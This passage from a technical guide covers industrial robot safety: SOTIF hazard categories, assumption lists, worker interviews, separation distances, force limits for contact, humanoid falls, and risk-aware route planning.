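ISO 21448 aims to shrink both unsafe groups, the known and the unknown. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and reducing the risk then moves it to known and safe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) regards the explicit treatment of unknown unsafe situations as the novel part of the standard. According to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, ISO 21448 suggests STPA for finding triggering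 conditions, so the two can be used together.

The word "known" doesn't specify who knows, which was the problem with the wet floor. A firm that uses the four groups should write down who knows about each situation. Otherwise, it may treat a situation as known when the only warning is in a manual nobody has read.

Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*, applied this approach to four automated industrial vehicles, including a forklift, in a European research project. They listed the situations in which the vehicles would operate, rated them for exposure and severity, and chose the most critical combinations for trials at a proving ground in Austria. Their list had five kinds of weather, three road conditions, three levels of visibility and two states of the data connection. These give 90 combinations, or 2,520 across the project's 28 operating scenarios.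 The team put the full number of combinations in the millions, so it had to leave nearly all of them out. (Engineers can also have a computer search for dangerous combinations in simulation.)

The trials revealed several weaknesses that a search for broken parts would have missed. The forklift failed to detect objects 29 and 39 centimetres high. It braked only when something entered a narrow zone, probably no wider than the vehicle, and there were a couple of hits or near misses when pedestrians approached from the side. The forklift took about half a second to stop, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the team used for another vehicle, covers about 80 centimetres. Kivikangas and colleagues recommended a larger outer zone in which the forklift would slow down, partly because nearby workers could not tell whether it had detected them.

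The trials show that the approach can be useful outside public roads, but ISO 21448 itself applies only to road vehicles in series production. A factory that follows it voluntarily still has to meet the machinery rules. The standard also excludes fire, toxic substances and similar hazards unless the vehicle's intended functions directly cause them. An assessor who applied the same exclusion in a warehouse could overlook flammable or toxic goods on the pallets.

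A carmaker can also collect data from thousands of identical cars on similar roads, while a factory may have only twelve robots in a building unlike any other. But a factory has more control over its surroundings. DGUV assumes that technical and organisational measures can prevent more harm on closed company premises than in public traffic. For example, a warehouse can keep robots out of an aisle while anyone is working there. The site then doesn't need to understand the situations it has excluded, as long as the exclusion holds.

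### What each protection depends on

An assumption list pairs each protection with the conditions it needs to work. It is particularly useful for finding hazards that somebody considered and wrongly dismissed, because the reason for dismissing them is an assumption. For each protection, the assessor can imagine that someone was hurt even though nothing broke, and ask which assumption must have been false.

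Leveson and Thomas give examples from TCAS, the system that warns pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. TCAS had to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, and the designers recorded that this was because commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots. If a faster airliner enters service, engineers can find every design decision that depended on the old figure. The designers also assumed that all aircraft carry a working transponder, since TCAS cannot display an aircraft without one.

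The list is of little use if nobody checks it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The safety arrangements were based on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that the airline involved trained its pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, if it conflicted with the controller's instructions. Leveson and Thomas report that the first assumption had been untrue at night for a while and that the second had been untrue for a long time. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking the training or the person responsible was not doing it.

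They also describe a chemical company whose engineers had classed a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. Its composition and manufacture later changed, and it contributed to explosions at two of the company's plants. The designers of a new plant still relied on the original classification, even though the reason for it no longer held, and that plant had a serious accident as well.

A list for the machines in this reference could begin like this.

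| Protection | What must be true | Sign that it may no longer be true | Who would see the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 20 cm above the floor | Nobody puts a hand or head below that height | A work order for a job at floor level | Maintenance planner |
| Stopping distance for dry concrete | The floor is dry whenever robots run | Scrubbing hours overlap with robot hours | Cleaning supervisor |
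| Emergency stop before removing an obstruction | Everyone who might remove one follows the rule | The log shows more obstructions removed than emergency stops | Shift manager |
| Crossing accepted for 20 people a day | Few people use it | A higher count at lunchtime | Site safety officer |
| Drivers keep clear of turning trucks | Every driver knows the truck's route | The map changes but the road signs do not | Control room |

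The last two columns matter most. "People follow the rule" is hard to verify, but a shift manager who sees 60 removed obstructions and 15 emergency stops in one month knows that it is false.

Under ISO 21448, a supplier may develop a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but must document what it assumes about that vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies this rule to a driving planner, explains that the manufacturer who installs the component then checks whether the assumptions are valid. A robot buyer could ask for the same thing in the contract. The manufacturer would list its assumptions about floors, footwear and ladders, and the integrator would sign each one as true, false or unchecked for the site.

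### Walking round with the people who work there

Workers on the floor already know many of the answers to these questions. After the forklift accident, other employees told the Washington State FACE Program that strips of torn plastic often set off the alarms. The investigators' findings were preliminary, but this suggests that an assessor could have learned about the strips in a short conversation. The assessor could then have asked what people did when an alarm sounded.

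Assessors tend to consult people who are already involved with the robot. Belzile and colleagues, for example, questioned those who would help deploy it. This is a sensible way to learn about the robot's tasks, but it leaves out bystanders.

Jansen and colleagues held a workshop for robot makers, integrators, researchers and users. Fourteen people split into two groups, and each group spent forty minutes on a diagram of the causes and consequences of one event, such as a robot colliding with a person. The groups then swapped diagrams. The organisers had also planned a diagram for ordinary forklifts, but the participants did not know enough about them, so the organisers used published fact sheets instead. Only one participating organisation was listed as an end-user, and a forklift driver might have provided the missing knowledge.

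A walk-through is better when it takes place where and when the person works. The assessor should ask the night cleaner to show what she does, since people leave out steps that they no longer notice. These questions are a reasonable start:

- Where do you put your cart, ladder or tools while you work?
- When do you kneel, lie down, climb or reach under something?
- What do you do if a robot stops in your way?
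- What was different about the last bad night?
- Who comes here only once or twice a year?

Drivers can point out where they lose sight of an oncoming robot, and maintenance staff know which repairs they do with the power on. Workers will say little about shortcuts if their manager is listening or if the last person to admit one got a warning. They may also have stopped seeing a familiar hazard as dangerous. If the robots have not arrived yet, someone can push a cart of the same size along the planned route at the same speed so that people have something to react to.

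The teams using the other methods can build on these answers. If someone says "I park the cart against the racking", the HAZOP team can vary the cart's position. If someone says "we just pull the plastic off", the STPA team can add another reason why a worker might not press the emergency stop.

### Which method finds more

A firm that can afford only one method would like to know which finds the most hazards on the same robot. The evidence that supporters offer for STPA does not directly show this.

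Leveson and Thomas report that STPA would generate every dangerous scenario in the original TCAS analysis and many others. The original analysis used fault trees, diagrams that work back from an accident to its possible causes. Leveson calls it the most complete she had seen in 35 years, which makes it a demanding comparison. But STPA did not exist when engineers certified TCAS, so its developers applied it later to a system they already knew well.

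*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that the method can be worth the engineers' time. However, the incidents concerned the reliability of online services, and people judged in hindsight that the analysis would have prevented them.

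In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), experts judged which methods suit control rooms for remotely operated ships. They considered technical hazards, human hazards and those covered by ISO 21448. STPA and HAZOP cover all three or could be extended to do so. Failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail, does not cover the ISO 21448 hazards. The experts did not assess how well each method covers a category, so their table can help a firm rule out an unsuitable method but not choose the best one.

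None of these comparisons gives the number of hazards that two methods find on the same robot, or shows how far two teams agree when they use the same method. A firm can get a rough idea of agreement by having two teams analyse one aisle separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

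40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

which leaves about ten that both teams missed. If only ten hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and the teams would have missed about as many as they found. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because people with similar training tend to notice the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. An operator and a cleaner may therefore be worth more on the second team than another robot engineer.

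Language models may speed up the paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) builds one into a tool for carrying out the analysis and keeping its parts linked. A model can quickly suggest circumstances for every box in a table, including some that a tired team would skip. But it cannot take the yearly bolt check into account unless somebody supplies that information, and people may stop looking for hazards once the table is full of plausible entries.

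A tool that completes hazard tables faster doesn't necessarily find more real hazards. Before relying on one, a firm could test it on a dozen of its own unpublished near misses, giving the model a description of the site from before each one and counting how many it identifies. Famous accidents would be a poor test because they may be in the model's training data. The firm should also count the false suggestions, since somebody has to check each one, and give the same descriptions to an experienced assessor for comparison.

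### Why the search is never complete

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe command "provably complete". This is reasonable if it means that every unsafe command must belong to one of the four, but an analyst can still miss a controller, a command or a circumstance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use artificial intelligence, notes that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model. Analysts can also miss quantities in a HAZOP study or protections in an assumption list.

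*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain they have found every significant risk. That is convincing, but using such a method does not provide that certainty either. The site also changes after the analysis ends. A supplier may switch to a different film, or a new tenant may open a door into the aisle, creating a hazard that did not exist during the analysis.

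An auditor should not accept the statement "all hazards have been identified". A more useful record lists the methods the team used, who took part, how many hours they spent, which questions they skipped and when they last found a new hazard. If the team found six new hazards on the final afternoon, it stopped too early. Finding none that afternoon doesn't show that the list is complete, because the team may only have run out of ideas.

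## Physical limits that do not depend on the robot's task

Because no search finds every hazard, engineers also limit the harm a robot can do, regardless of what makes it move. They can limit its speed, force and reach, and keep it a minimum distance from people. An arm that cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second stays within that limit after a programming mistake, a sensor fault, an accidental restart or an unforeseen event. The designer has to know how a blow at that speed affects a person, but doesn't have to predict its cause.

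In the hypothetical warehouse, a cap on the robot's pulling force would give some protection from trailing film, and also from straps, hoses and sleeves that nobody had listed as hazards.

Limits built into the hardware hold despite almost any programming mistake, because software cannot make a weak motor strong or drive a joint through a steel stop. A safety function that monitors speed also keeps working when the task software is wrong, but someone can enter the wrong speed limit. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires a checksum, a number calculated from the safety settings that changes if anyone alters them. It also requires integrators to assess cyber threats, since an intruder who can switch off safety functions can remove every limit that depends on them.

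Limits on reach are the simplest. If a bolted stop keeps an arm from swinging over a walkway, people on the walkway do not need a sensor or a warning to protect them from it. A kerb or a row of steel posts does the same for a mobile robot. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 robotics experts in Europe by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, found that more than 40% of participants used laser scanners, light curtains and limits on a robot's joints or space. Fewer than 5% mentioned touch-sensitive robot skin.

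### How far away a robot must start to stop

The protective separation distance is the closest a person may come to a moving robot before the robot must begin to stop. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains that this distance applies to everyone in the shared workspace and to every moving part of the robot. The distance is therefore the same for a lost visitor as for a trained operator.

The aim is for the robot to stand still before the person can reach it. Both of them keep moving after the sensor detects the person, so the distance has to cover:

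- the person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes
- the robot's travel before its brakes act
- the robot's braking distance
- allowances for an arm that reaches into the protective field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions.

As a formula:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

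Standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, the allowances come to 0.3 metres, and the robot slows down evenly, so its braking distance is half its speed times its braking time. At 1 metre per second, it brakes in 0.4 seconds. In the 0.5 seconds it takes to react and brake, the person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, and the robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With the allowances, the total is 1.4 metres. The table repeats this calculation for two other speeds with the same brakes.

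| Robot's speed | Braking time | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking distance | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.30 m | 0.66 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 1.40 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 2.74 m |

The person's travel is the largest part of the total in every row, so any delay in stopping the robot increases the total considerably. When the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres.

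Hartmann and colleagues report that this calculation, which came from the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, is now a binding part of ISO 10218-2. The result still depends on the figures used. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculated about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculated only 0.236 metres for a larger arm moving at up to 5 metres per second, before allowances for reach and the person's position.

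The second result looks too short. It is based on a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time. Using 25 centimetres instead gives a result of 0.44 metres. An integrator should take the stopping time and distance from the same stop, at the speed the robot will actually have.

The calculation does not depend on why the robot is moving or why someone is approaching, but it does assume how fast the person moves and how well the robot brakes. A person running at 3 metres per second needs 2.1 metres of separation from the robot in the second row. If a wet floor halves that robot's braking, the required separation is about 2.2 metres. The cleaner injured in October would have been far enough away if the floor had been dry.

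### What the distance costs

An arm that reaches 1 metre in every direction and moves at 1 metre per second needs a clear circle of about 18 square metres. At 2 metres per second, it needs about 44 square metres. A larger circle takes up more floor space and also interrupts the robot more often, because more people walk into it by accident and each of them stops the robot.

Suppose a robot makes 100 parts an hour at 2 metres per second and 67 at 1 metre per second if nobody interrupts it, and it stops for 20 seconds whenever someone enters its protective field. The field is larger when the robot moves faster, so in a quiet hall people enter it 30 times an hour at the higher speed and 5 times at the lower. The robot then makes 83 parts an hour at the higher speed and 65 at the lower. If three times as many people walk past, it makes 50 parts an hour at the higher speed, because it is stopped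 half the time, and 61 at the lower.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tried to find the best compromise from observation. They used a camera to record where people went at two working robot cells, at two companies, over several shifts. They then replayed those movements against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and added the time lost by running at the speed it allows. In one cell they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Output rose by 9% on average across the two cells, a result they consider indicative rather than representative.

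Such recordings don't have to weaken the protection of bystanders. If every available field is large enough to protect anyone who walks up, the recording only helps determine which of these safe fields is most productive. Trimming one side of a field below that size because nobody was recorded there could endanger infrequent visitors, such as the contractor who checks the racking bolts once a year and would probably not have been in the recording.

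Bajrami and colleagues also cite a study in which 75% of German integrators said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The complaint is plausible, though integrators have an interest in looser limits. The two companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, because any change required a new risk assessment. This slows improvements, but it also makes it harder for a manager to shrink a protective field when the robots fall behind their target.

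### How fast a robot may touch someone

Some jobs bring people and robots closer together than these distances allow. The integrator can then allow contact but limit its force, a method called power and force limiting. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as a robot of mass M hitting a body part of mass m, with a spring of stiffness k between them representing the flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed as follows.

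1. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at Mv/(M + m). At this moment the flesh is under the most pressure.
2. By then the two have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = Mm/(M + m). This is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses.
3. The lost energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k).
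4. If F is the largest force the body part should have to bear, the two energies are equal when v = F/√(μk).

Whether the two then bounce apart or stay in contact does not affect the result, because the force has already peaked.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force, stiffness and mass for twelve body regions. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 standard includes these contact limits unchanged. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms.

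For a hand, the reduced mass is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 10.6 = 0.57 kilograms. The force limit is 140 newtons and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, so the permitted speed is 140 ÷ √(0.57 × 75,000) = 0.68 metres per second. For a chest, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 ÷ 50 = 8 kilograms. The force limit is the same and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, so the permitted speed is 140 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) = 0.31 metres per second.

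These speeds are based on the limits for slow, sustained pressure. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the force in a contact shorter than half a second if the person can move away, except on the face and skull.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed at the force limit | Speed for a brief blow | Speed if the part cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.68 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
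| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

A hand can tolerate contact with a much faster robot than a chest can, because the hand is light and gives way. The last column applies when the body part is pinned against something, such as a bench, and cannot give way.

The method suits light arms. Even with the doubled force limit, a loaded mobile robot of 600 kilograms could touch a standing person's lower leg at only 0.13 metres per second. The formula gives almost the same speed, 0.12 metres per second, for a 300-tonne haul truck, although it would clearly be unsafe for such a truck to roll into someone. This is because the formula limits only the first peak of force. As Zanella and colleagues point out, a robot much heavier than the body part still has most of its energy after that peak and can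 go on pushing. Safety around mobile robots and trucks therefore has to depend mainly on keeping them away from people.

### The experiments behind the limits

The force limits come largely from research on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person first felt pain (Zanella et al.). German accident insurers had earlier published recommendations based on other measurements. Because pain usually starts before injury, a robot that stays below the pain limit should not injure anyone.

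Researchers have also measured injury directly, for instance by finding how much energy it takes to fracture a skull. They mostly used dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These methods provide good information about broken bones but little about bruises and other mild injuries in living people, which is one reason the pain limits are still in use.

In experiments at DLR, the German aerospace centre, a lightweight arm struck soft material such as lamb tissue and artificial skin with a knife, a needle and a screwdriver. Hamrikova and colleagues report that the tools cut and pierced deeply when the robot had no collision detection. When the robot detected collisions and stopped automatically, the forces were much lower and the researchers observed no injuries. They still concluded that robots working with people should not carry sharp-edged tools.

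The Mainz study tested healthy adults, so it provides no direct evidence about a child on a factory tour or an elderly visitor with thin skin. It also measured slow pressure, and the doubled thresholds for brief blows rest on other research. Newer experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues have measured pain in collisions and distinguished the first feeling of pain from the most that people can bear. ISO began revising the thresholds in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute.

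### Disputes about the formula

The most serious dispute concerns trapped body parts. For slow, pressing contact, ISO/TS 15066 uses the lower force limit but calculates the speed limit as if the body part could move away. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped part should count as immovable, so the calculation should use the robot's whole effective mass instead of the reduced mass. For the hand in the table, this lowers the speed limit from 0.68 to 0.16 metres per second. If they are right, and their physics appears sound, an integrator who uses the ISO formula for a hand resting on a bench may allow the robot to move four times too fast. Measuring the contact force on the finished installation could reveal the mistake.

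The mass to use for the robot is also in dispute. An arm's effective mass in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of impact, but the ISO rule uses a fixed figure. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of one light arm at points 5 centimetres apart across its workspace and in 20 directions at each point. On average, the speeds permitted using the fixed ISO mass were between 56% and 90% of those permitted using the posture-based masses. The rule is usually cautious, but it permits too much speed in postures where the effective mass exceeds the ISO figure.

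ISO/TS 15066 limits force as well as pressure, and a larger contact area lowers only the pressure. This weakens a further argument by Zanella and colleagues, that the force limits assume a contact area of a square centimetre or less, so a robot with twice the area could move twice as fast. Soft padding can lower the peak force of a blow by making the contact less stiff, but a strong motor that keeps pushing a wide, soft plate could still press hard enough to crack a rib.

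Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm yield as if it were lighter, so that the formula permits it to move faster. They tested it in simulations of two arms. The higher speed limit depends on the controller working properly at the moment of impact, and therefore protects less well against unforeseen faults than a light arm would.

A similar objection applies to robots that adjust their speed to the body part they are about to touch. Zanella and colleagues estimate that such a robot could move more than ten times faster than one that must always allow for a trapped face. The ratio is rough, since their figures imply a speed of about 2 metres per second for contact with a free hand, while the force limit in the table would give 1.4 for the same robot arm. More importantly, the robot would have to predict the contact correctly. Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping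 people at a distance will often remain better for fast work.

### Injuries that get past the limits

All these limits concern a robot's own movement towards a person, but people can be hurt in other ways. The bear repellent at Robbinsville injured people whom no robot had touched or approached. A robot can also drop what it is carrying. A 10-kilogram box that falls from 2 metres lands at about 6 metres per second, however slowly the robot was moving.

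If a robot brakes hard for someone in its path, a badly stacked pallet may slide off the front towards that person. Gentler braking reduces this risk but requires a larger separation distance. Bajrami and colleagues mention that arms carrying heavy loads must also not brake so hard that they overstrain the workpiece or the fixture holding it.

Force limits don't make sharp tools safe, because a sharp tool concentrates the force on a small area. A push through a square millimetre of screwdriver tip exerts a hundred times the pressure of the same push through a square centimetre of rounded housing. A rigid gripper can injure someone even without a sharp edge. The robot that broke a boy's finger at the Moscow chess tournament reportedly had a force-limiting mode, but Hamrikova and colleagues note that it had a rigid gripper and no sensor to detect people.

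A separation distance protects only people the sensor detects. Limits on speed and force also protect someone lying below the scanner's field, so they are worth having even on a robot with excellent sensors.

A robot can also push an object into a person, such as a cart, a door or a stack of crates. The scanner may detect nobody in its field, and the object may have a hard corner instead of a padded bumper like the robot's. Capping motor force helps if the robot starts from rest against the object, but helps much less if the robot is already moving, because a 600-kilogram robot at 1 metre per second carries 300 joules of kinetic energy. According to the body model, a chest can absorb about 1.6 joules in a brief blow before the force exceeds the limit.

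The three injuries in the invented warehouse show how unevenly the limits work.

| Limit | Film pulls a cart into a cleaner | Robot drives over a hand | Robot slides on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | The cart hits more gently | Little help, because the robot's weight does the damage | A shorter slide and a lighter blow |
| Cap on motor force | The robot may stall before the cart moves far | Little help, unless the wheel cannot climb over the hand | No help, because the robot is already braking |
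| Restricted area | Helps if carts and robots have separate lanes | Helps if a kerb keeps the wheels away from the racking | Helps if robots stay out while someone scrubs |
| Separation distance | No help, because nobody is in the field | No help, because the scanner cannot detect the hand | Helps only if someone calculated it for a wet floor |

Restricting the area comes closest to preventing all three, but it takes the most floor space and requires someone to keep carts and cleaners out of the robots' lanes.

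### When stopping is the wrong response

Most safety functions stop the robot. Standing still is a good safe state for a low cart on a level floor, because the cart stays where it is even without power. For other machines, the designer has to check whether stopping is safe.

- An arm that has pinned someone's hand and then locks its joints keeps the hand pinned. People nearby need a way to move the arm without power, and need to know how.
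- A gripper that depends on compressed air or electricity may drop its load when the supply fails.
- A haul truck that halts just beyond a crest becomes an obstacle for the driver behind it.
- A forklift that stops with its forks raised leaves a load hanging over whoever comes to find out what is wrong.

In each case the remedy is to make the stop harmless or to choose a different safe state. For example, a spring can keep a gripper closed without power, and a truck can roll on to a lay-by if its steering and brakes still work. The second remedy is weaker because it relies on parts of the machine that may have caused the stop.

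An assessor can find such problems by asking what the robot will do in the first minute after it stops, both with and without power. The answer may vary with the robot's posture and load, so one demonstration with an empty robot is not enough.

### Humanoids that fall

A two-legged humanoid robot has no safe state while upright, because it must constantly correct its balance and falls if it loses power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* quotes a safety engineer who says, "It can fall over and crush you," and reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (91 kilograms).

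By a rough calculation, if a robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 80 kilograms topples like a stiff pole, its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres and the fall releases about 670 joules. Its head hits the floor at around 7 metres per second even if the robot was standing still, so limiting its walking speed does not prevent this. The usual protective stop could increase the danger, because cutting the power when someone comes within 1.4 metres would let the robot fall while that person is close enough to be hit.

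Manufacturers have proposed ways for robots to fall more safely. According to Mint, the German company Neura Robotics says that if, for example, a knee joint stops responding, its 80-kilogram model first tries to regain its balance and collapses onto itself if it cannot. This would keep the fall close to the robot's feet. However, this is the founder's own description, and a controlled collapse presumably needs some working joints and software just when something has failed. A robot that takes a quick step to regain its balance may also step into somebody.

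Other companies keep people away from their robots. Agility, an American manufacturer, has humanoids working inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. This fences robots off again and gives up much of the reason for building one that can walk among people. But it protects bystanders from a falling robot, whatever the cause of the fall, if the cage is strong enough and its walls are far enough from the robot.

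Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots, but this is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids have worked near people so far. Mint also mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, including control methods for handling falls and failed parts. It also found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

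### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers the risk of an industrial robot losing its balance. BSI, the British standards body, wrote in a proposal for such a standard that the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

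ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. Franklin told ZDNet Korea (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that the project was approved in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and aims to publish the standard in May 2028. The experts struggled to define a humanoid because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so they chose to cover any industrial mobile robot that must actively balance, whatever its shape. This is sensible because a two-wheeled robot that falls when its power fails poses much the same danger as a two-legged one.

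ISO lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft, an early stage at which its requirements can still change. According to DIN, the draft does not cover underground work, explosive atmospheres, or loads such as molten metal and acids. A humanoid that carries acid would therefore need a separate assessment of what happens to the acid when the robot falls.

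Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require a robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. The speed limit should soften collisions while the robot is walking, and the frequent updates should help it keep its balance, but neither limits the harm if it falls.

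Many specialists seem uneasy, according to Fraunhofer IPA's survey. Of the 97 people who answered a question about using humanoids safely at their site, 54% expected additional safety challenges, 33% were unsure how to integrate them safely, and 13% expected no additional challenges. (Elsewhere, the survey inconsistently gives the unsure share as 83%.) Among participants with risk assessment experience, 53% considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. The survey dates from winter 2024, when few participants can have worked with a humanoid, so the answers reflect expectations more than experience. The institute also develops the kind of safety tools that participants said they wanted.

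Until ISO 25785-1 is published, an integrator who wants to use a humanoid has to use the general method of ISO 12100 to assess the risk of a fall. The assessment should at least establish how far the robot and its load can reach when they fall in any direction, and who could be within that distance.

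## Building safety into the software that plans and learns

Physical limits reduce the harm a robot can do when it encounters someone, but its planning software largely determines how often it encounters people and how fast it is moving when it does. If a planner scores plans only on throughput, engineers can modify it to account for people in several ways. These methods differ mainly in what information the software needs about its surroundings.

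### Two routes to the loading dock

Suppose a fleet of robots carries pallets to a loading dock. The short route takes 40 seconds and goes over a blind pedestrian crossing, where racking hides people until they step out. A detour around the crossing takes 46 seconds. The fleet makes a million trips a year. If all of them used the short route, the firm should expect 0.12 injuries a year, or one in about eight years. If all of them used the detour, it should expect 0.02, or one in fifty years. (All these numbers are invented.)

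A planner that scores only travel time picks the short route on every trip, which saves the fleet about 1,670 hours of driving a year.

The designer can add a penalty for risk, so that the planner looks for the lowest value of

score = travel time + penalty × expected injuries per trip

The detour takes 6 seconds longer and avoids 0.1 injuries per million trips, so the planner will choose it only if the penalty exceeds 6 ÷ 0.0000001 = 60 million seconds per injury. That is nearly 16,700 hours of robot time, or about $333,000 at the $20 an hour used earlier for running time. By Sandee's figures, a worker's injury costs up to $188,000, so a planner whose penalty covered only the firm's own costs would still drive over the crossing. The firm can set a higher penalty, but then a manager has to decide how many hours of robot time an injury is worth.

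A hard constraint is a limit that the planner may not break, however much output it would gain by doing so. If the limit is 0.05 expected injuries per million trips and the short route exceeds it, the planner has to take the detour, even if that adds a minute to the trip. This method doesn't require putting a price on an injury, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Both methods rely on the risk estimate. Suppose the assessor counted people on a quiet morning and found only a thirtieth of the real number, as in the canteen example. The estimate for the short route would then be 0.004 injuries per million trips instead of 0.12.

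| Rule | Choice with the correct estimate | Choice with the mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | Short route (40 against 46) | Short route (40 against 46) |
| Penalty of 34 million seconds, or $188,000 | Short route (44.1 against 46.7) | Short route (40.1 against 46.7) |
| Penalty of 100 million seconds | Detour (48 against 52) | Short route (40.4 against 48) |
| At most 0.05 expected injuries per million trips | Detour | Short route |
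| No driving over the crossing | Detour | Detour |

A larger penalty would not correct the mistake. The wrong estimate makes the short route look safer than the detour, so raising the penalty only makes the detour look worse. The ban on the crossing still works because it refers to a place on the map and needs no estimate. But the ban also sends robots the long way round at night, when the crossing may be empty, and it does not cover a second crossing that is missing from the map.

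### A cap on average harm

Some planners learn their behaviour instead of comparing listed routes. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. If the reward is pallets delivered, the software will learn to use the crossing. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number for harm and a cap on it:

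maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ cap

A common way to train such software is to adjust the penalty automatically. The training program raises the penalty while average harm is above the cap and lowers it when harm falls below the cap, so the designer doesn't have to work out the 60 million seconds.

The weakness is that the cap applies to an average. Suppose the cap is 0.07 injuries per million trips. Always taking the detour would keep harm well below this, but the software can earn more reward by sending a random half of trips over the crossing. Expected harm is then (0.12 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.07, which meets the cap, and the average trip takes 43 seconds. Each robot that uses the crossing still puts people there in as much danger as before.

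An average can also hide a dangerous place. If nine aisles each have an expected 0.01 injuries per million trips and a tenth has 0.61, the average across equally busy aisles is again 0.07. The low rates in the other nine don't protect the night cleaner who scrubs the tenth. A designer can set a separate cap for each aisle or hour, or limit the worst few percent of outcomes instead of the average. Even then, unless the cap is zero, an injury can happen without the software breaking its constraint.

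Rare injuries are also hard to learn from. At 0.12 injuries per million trips, a simulation would need about 800 million trips to produce a hundred injuries. Designers therefore usually train on more frequent events, such as close passes, and hope that these indicate danger. The simulation must also contain whatever causes the harm. Software trained in a simulated warehouse with no loose film will not learn that film can snag a cart.

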